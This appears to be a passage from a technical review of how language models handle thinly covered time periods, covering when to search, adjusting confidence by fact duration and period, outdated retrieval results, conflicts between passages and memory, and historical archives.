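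Finally, the researchers should strengthen and weaken the signal to see whether this changes how many questions about the thin decade the model declines. Without that step, a successful probe would show only that the activations contain information about coverage, and the model might still answer questions about both decades with the same confidence.

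## Retrieval and other remedies

A model with access to search can answer a question about last month's election through retrieval, which means finding documents when the user asks and answering from them instead of from memory. But a model that is overconfident in its answer may not search. The archive it searches can also be incomplete or out of date, and when a document disagrees with the model's memory, the model has to choose between them.

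### When a model decides to search

Searching takes time and money, so many systems have the model answer from memory first and search only if the model's confidence is below a threshold. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) supports this rule by showing that answers from memory become less accurate as the model's token probabilities fall.

The rule fails in a thin period if confidence doesn't fall with accuracy. Suppose a system searches whenever the model's confidence is below 70%, and a search gives the right answer 85% of the time, whether or not the model already knew it. Each period has 100 questions. In the dense period, the model gives 80 answers at 90% confidence, of which 72 are right, and 20 at 50% confidence, of which 10 are right. In the thin period, its confidence is the same, but only 40 of the 80 confident answers are right.

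| Case | Right from memory | Searches | Right with the threshold | Right if it always searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense period | 82 | 20 | 89 | 85 |
| Thin period, same confidence | 50 | 20 | 57 | 85 |
| Thin period, confidence lowered to 50% | 50 | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Thin period, confidence lowered to 50%, thin archive | 50 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

In the dense period, using the threshold works better than searching every time. In the thin period, if the model's confidence stays the same, it never checks its 40 confident errors, and the system gets 28 fewer questions right than if it always searched. Lowering the model's confidence to match its accuracy solves this problem.

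The last row assumes that the archive also covers the period poorly, so a search succeeds only 40% of the time. The system would then do better to trust the model's memory, which is right half the time. The best threshold equals the success rate of a search, so it should be lower for periods the archive covers poorly.

Searching can also make answers worse in practice. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) gave two open Qwen3 models Wikipedia passages. On trivia questions, the larger model was right 68.2% of the time from memory but only 61.6% of the time with five passages. The passages changed 9.2% of its answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong. The model's confidence was still useful for deciding when to search. With a limit averaging half a passage per question, searching when the model was least confident beat the best rule that ignored confidence by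 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points across all seven settings. The researchers didn't sort the questions by date, so the gains may not hold for periods the model knows little about.

Current AI agents often fail to search when nothing in the question suggests that their knowledge may be wrong. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight models on people who had died or left office after the models' cutoffs. They asked direct questions, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive, and indirect ones, such as which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for a book. They kept an indirect question only if the model always recommended the person when it couldn't search.

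At high reasoning effort, nearly all the systems answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. Accuracy on the indirect questions was lower by a median of 27.5 points, and at low effort the median gap was 40.5 points. In most systems, more than three-quarters of these failures happened because the system never checked whether the person was alive. The gap was smaller for people who had left office (15 points at high effort), probably because models have learned that officeholders change often.

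Because of how the questions were chosen, these errors are more common than they would be in ordinary use. The deaths also came after the cutoff, so questions about them test whether a model doubts an old fact rather than whether it notices thin coverage. But a death in the last month before the cutoff could cause the same error if the training text contains only a few reports of it.

Models search much more often when a question is obviously about recent news. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave commercial models 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 1% of the questions about widely known facts and at least 90% of the news questions. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it answered 38 of the 39 it searched for correctly. Its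 prompt, unlike GPT-5 mini's, included an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts.

The wording of the questions explains part of this. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 others. Each model's score was the share of questions it searched for and got right, minus roughly the share it failed to search for. For GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, this score was about 0.84 on news questions with a cue and 0.57 on those without. The test also covers only the two extremes. It has no questions about the last months before a cutoff, where a model has some knowledge and may be less likely to search.

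### Predicting which facts have changed

A system can avoid relying on the model's confidence by estimating how long a fact of that kind usually stays true. Zhang and Choi were the first to study this closely. They trained a predictor on facts with known durations, then used it to lower a model's confidence:

$$c_m=c\sum_{d\ge m}P(d)$$

Here *c* is the original confidence, *m* is the time between training and the question, and *P(d)* is the predicted probability that the fact lasts for duration *d*. Suppose a model names a team's coach with 80% confidence, and the predicted chance that a coach stays at least three years is 40%. Three years after training, the adjusted confidence is 32%.

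Zhang and Choi tested two systems trained on answers from 2018 against the correct answers for 2021. T5 answered from memory, while DPR searched a copy of Wikipedia. Of the 322 questions, 157 had new answers by 2021, and T5's accuracy fell from 36.0% to 17.4%. The table shows the expected calibration error for 2021.

| Adjustment to confidence | T5 | DPR with 2018 Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
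| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction by predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero confidence in every answer that had changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

According to the paper's summary, the method cuts calibration error by 50–60%, but by these figures the cuts were 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. Reaching 56% and 60% required knowing exactly which answers had changed. The method also barely improved discrimination, with T5's AUROC staying at 0.77 and DPR's rising from 0.63 to 0.65. Most of the benefit came from lowering confidence overall, since reducing every answer's confidence by the same amount achieved about 63% of the improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR.

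Giving DPR a 2021 copy of Wikipedia raised its accuracy from 17.1% to 19.6%, but its calibration error fell only to 0.370. With the 2018 copy, adjusting DPR's confidence left accuracy unchanged and lowered the error to 0.235. DPR and the program that estimated its confidence were both trained on 2018 answers, so neither learned from the newer copy how often DPR's answers had become outdated. Current systems are far more accurate, but one could similarly get better documents without getting better at judging its own answers.

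A system can also use predicted duration to decide when to search. Zhang and Choi had T5 answer first and searched 2021 Wikipedia only if the answer was at least 50% likely to have changed. This hybrid searched for 45.7% of the questions and got 20.5% right, compared with 19.6% for DPR with the same archive. The gain was only about three questions, so the main benefit was avoiding more than half the searches. Such a rule can trigger a search even when the model's confidence in its answer is high.

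The method helps only with facts that change, because it measures the risk that an answer is out of date, not how well the model learned it. It would leave a model's confidence about a flood three weeks before the cutoff or a ninth-century battle almost unchanged, since facts about past events don't go out of date.

### When the archive returns old answers

Searches sometimes rank outdated pages above newer ones, and *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) lists this as a cause of failure. Training data has a similar problem, because many old copies of a fact can outweigh a few new ones.

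Sorting documents by date can hide the relevant one. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) stored 130 old facts about software, such as settings, followed by their 130 replacements. A small model then answered a question about each current value.

| Method | Right | Outdated answers | Questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.5% | 36.1% | 130 |
| Retrieval sorted by date | 50.8% | 0.8% | 72 |
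| Memory that records which fact replaced which | 98.5% | 0% | 129 |

Sorting by date reduced outdated answers from about 47 to one, but the system no longer attempted 58 of the questions. The newest statements were often about other software and probably displaced the relevant one. The system was right on about 66 of the 72 questions it attempted, so a user who mainly wants to avoid outdated answers might accept this trade.

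Yadav then added the old statements again at the end, as if the system had reread an old file. Date-sorted retrieval fell to 6.9% accuracy, and the memory system fell to 10.8%. The web has the same problem when a site republishes an old page under a new date. Blocking values that the system had already replaced raised the memory system's accuracy back to 97.7%, but this rule would be wrong if a project really returned to an old setting. No method can distinguish a reread file from a real return using only the values and their order, because both produce the sequence old, new, old.

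The study was small and had only a single run. Yadav designed the block after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases. He also counted outdated answers by matching text, which can miss a paraphrase. But the limit on what dates can reveal doesn't depend on the model.

### Weighing a document against memory

When a search does find a document, the model has to decide how far to trust it. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote three passages for each of 3,629 questions about news events. One supported the right answer, one supported a false answer, and one lacked the answer. Half the events dated from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' cutoffs, and the other half from November 2024 to April 2026, after them.

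The table shows how often models gave the false answer when they received the false passage. The first prompt allowed them to use both the passage and their memory and give the answer they believed. The second instructed them to check the passage's reliability, then either answer from it or decline.

| Model | Both sources, before cutoff | Both sources, after cutoff | Check passage, before cutoff | Check passage, after cutoff |
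|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 87.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 86.8% | 76.9% |

With the first prompt, every model accepted more false answers about events after its cutoff. The models could answer at most 10% of those questions from memory, so they had little to check a plausible passage against. Trusting the passage was usually reasonable, but it exposed the user to any error in the document.

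The instruction to check the passage made models more likely to accept false answers about earlier events, including on many questions they could answer correctly without a passage. It also reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mainly because the model declined to answer more often. Besides asking for a check, the prompt gave the passage priority over the model's memory.

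In a different prompt, Lai and Huang warned models that passages could be misleading and told them to put their own knowledge first. For events before the cutoff, this restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the right answers lost under the checking prompt, with almost no change in accuracy on true passages. The same instruction could reduce accuracy on recent facts if the model has learned an outdated answer. Lai and Huang didn't test that case, and they left out events from May to October 2024, so their results provide little evidence about the months when knowledge runs out.

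Training can also improve a model's confidence in answers based on documents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, rewarded a model for each answer according to both correctness and confidence:

$$r=2y-1-0.5(c-y)^2$$

In this formula, *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the average probability of the answer's tokens. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −1.41, and the same answer at 20% scores −1.02. The reward for declining is higher when most of the model's other attempts at the question are wrong. This training reduced average calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions.

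The researchers didn't report results by period. If the training questions mostly concern well-covered years, training could lower a model's average calibration error but leave it overconfident about thinly covered years. Developers could add dated questions about thinly covered periods to the training set, which might help with both recent events and the distant past.

### Searching for the distant past

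Retrieval helps less with old periods when the evidence is in manuscripts, scans or languages that a model reads badly. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning*, introduced HistBench, a set of 414 questions designed to resist simple searches and written mainly by historians and history students. The questions cover 29 languages and include handwriting, inscriptions and images.

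GPT-4o with web search answered 18.6% of the questions correctly. HistAgent, which gave GPT-4o tools for reading manuscripts, translating, finding images and searching scholarly literature, reached 28.5% in the conference version of *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning*, and 36.5% with two attempts. A general research agent scored only 19.6%, so the specialised tools seem to have mattered more than extra searching. GPT-4o is old, and current models would probably do better.

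Newer models still make many errors with old scans. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 70 questions about US Treasury records from 1793 to 2024, an archive of 1,435 scanned files with no machine-readable text. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 64.8% of its attempts right, and GPT-5.6 Terra did worst, with 16.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol was right on 73% of attempts with clear scans but only 25% with very blurry ones.

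Most failed attempts gave a wrong number rather than no number. In one record from 1945, a faint 8 looks like a 6, and 16 of 30 attempts read it as a 6, although the totals on the same page show that it must be an 8. In 72 of the 700 agent-question pairs, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times, so comparing its answers wouldn't have revealed the error. Tambi and colleagues didn't ask the agents how confident they were, but retrieval can replace a gap in memory with a reading error that is just as hard to notice.

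The quality of the archive matters too. In the test on China's imperial examinations, where reference works roughly doubled historians' scores, Gao and colleagues gave models passages from Chinese Wikipedia instead. The seven closed models averaged 20.2 with these passages and 23.1 without them when prompted to answer as historians. The researchers blame the archive's shortage of good ancient sources. Gemini 3 Pro did no better with more passages, scoring 27.4 with ten and 25.5 with 100.

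However, the models averaged only 17.7 with the standard prompt, so the passages may have helped somewhat. The prompts also differed in wording, so the effect of the passages can't be separated from the effect of the wording. A fairer test would give models the same reference works that the historians used.

### Alternatives to better search

A developer can also train the model on newer text, tell it the date, or correct its confidence afterwards. These methods don't all help with the same periods of thin knowledge.

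| Remedy | Months before the cutoff | Distant past |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on new text | Helps, but the new data will have a thin end too | Helps only if the text covers the past |
| Stating the cutoff and today's date | Helps with facts that may have changed | Little or no help |
| Correcting confidence by period | Should help if there are enough dated questions | Could help, but suitable questions are scarce |

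Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six small open models on web pages collected after their cutoffs, then tested the models on questions about daily news. Scores on events after the original cutoff rose in five of the six models. The average gain across all six was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on earlier events also rose in five models, probably because many of the new pages were fresh copies of older ones. No model's average score on 13 general tests changed by more than 0.01.

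The models also forgot a good deal, which these averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, OLMo2-7B corrected 26.0% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong. Across 191 comparisons, models lost roughly 0.6 right answers for each additional one they gained. The gains mostly remained after post-training, although one form of it slightly reduced them in Llama 3.1 8B.

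Öncel and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, so we can't tell from their study whether a model that learns about recent events also gets better at recognising what it has missed. They also don't report whether the forgotten facts were rare. If they were, an update could improve a model's knowledge of recent events while thinning its knowledge of some older periods. Training on digitised archives might help with the distant past, but they didn't try it.

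Telling a model today's date takes much less work. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) tested eight models with search in January 2026, and the best averaged only 46%. Some questions required finding someone connected with a past event and then checking that person's current situation. An instruction to give the current date priority over dates in retrieved documents raised accuracy on these questions to 40.4%.

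Knowing the current date can help a model choose a search query or recognise that an answer may no longer be true. But prompting often fails to change the year implied by a model's verb tenses, and GPT-4 declined most questions when Zhang and Choi stated its cutoff. Neither the current date nor the cutoff shows how much a model learned about any given period.

### Correcting confidence period by period

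Per-period correction uses a dated test to measure how overconfident a model is in each period, then adjusts its later answers. One simple version multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a factor *k_p* for the period:

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'}=k_p\,\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answers about a certain month but right only half the time. Confidence of 90% means odds of nine to one, and accuracy of 50% means even odds, so *k_p* is one-ninth. Confidence of 60% in an answer would then drop to 14%.

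Correcting confidence separately for each period could fix the search problem in the earlier example, because it moves answers about thin periods below equally confident answers about dense ones. A single correction for all periods wouldn't help such a system decide when to search, because it keeps all answers in the same order. Dong and colleagues point out that this kind of correction can't change which answers fall below a threshold tuned on test questions.

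No published study seems to have tested this method on thin periods, although multicalibration offers a way to do it. In the closest trial, Zhang and Choi lowered confidence equally for every answer, which removed a third of the calibration error for T5 and 40% for DPR. That is encouraging, but the adjustment corrected for outdated answers rather than poor coverage.

A test like Li and colleagues' would provide enough data for a rough correction for recent months. With 200 questions in a month and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 3.5 points. Splitting those questions into five confidence levels would raise it to about 8 points, so fitting one factor per month and smoothing it across neighbouring months is safer. The correction would also need to vary by subject, because knowledge of inflation figures lasts longer than knowledge of daily share prices. Developers would have to repeat the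 test for every new model, and the system would need to work out which period an undated question concerns.

The correction can't improve discrimination within a period, because it keeps the answers there in the same order.

For the distant past, it is hard to find questions that represent what users ask. Existing history tests include many questions that a model can answer from general chronology and few about things nobody recorded, so a correction fitted to them could leave the model overconfident.
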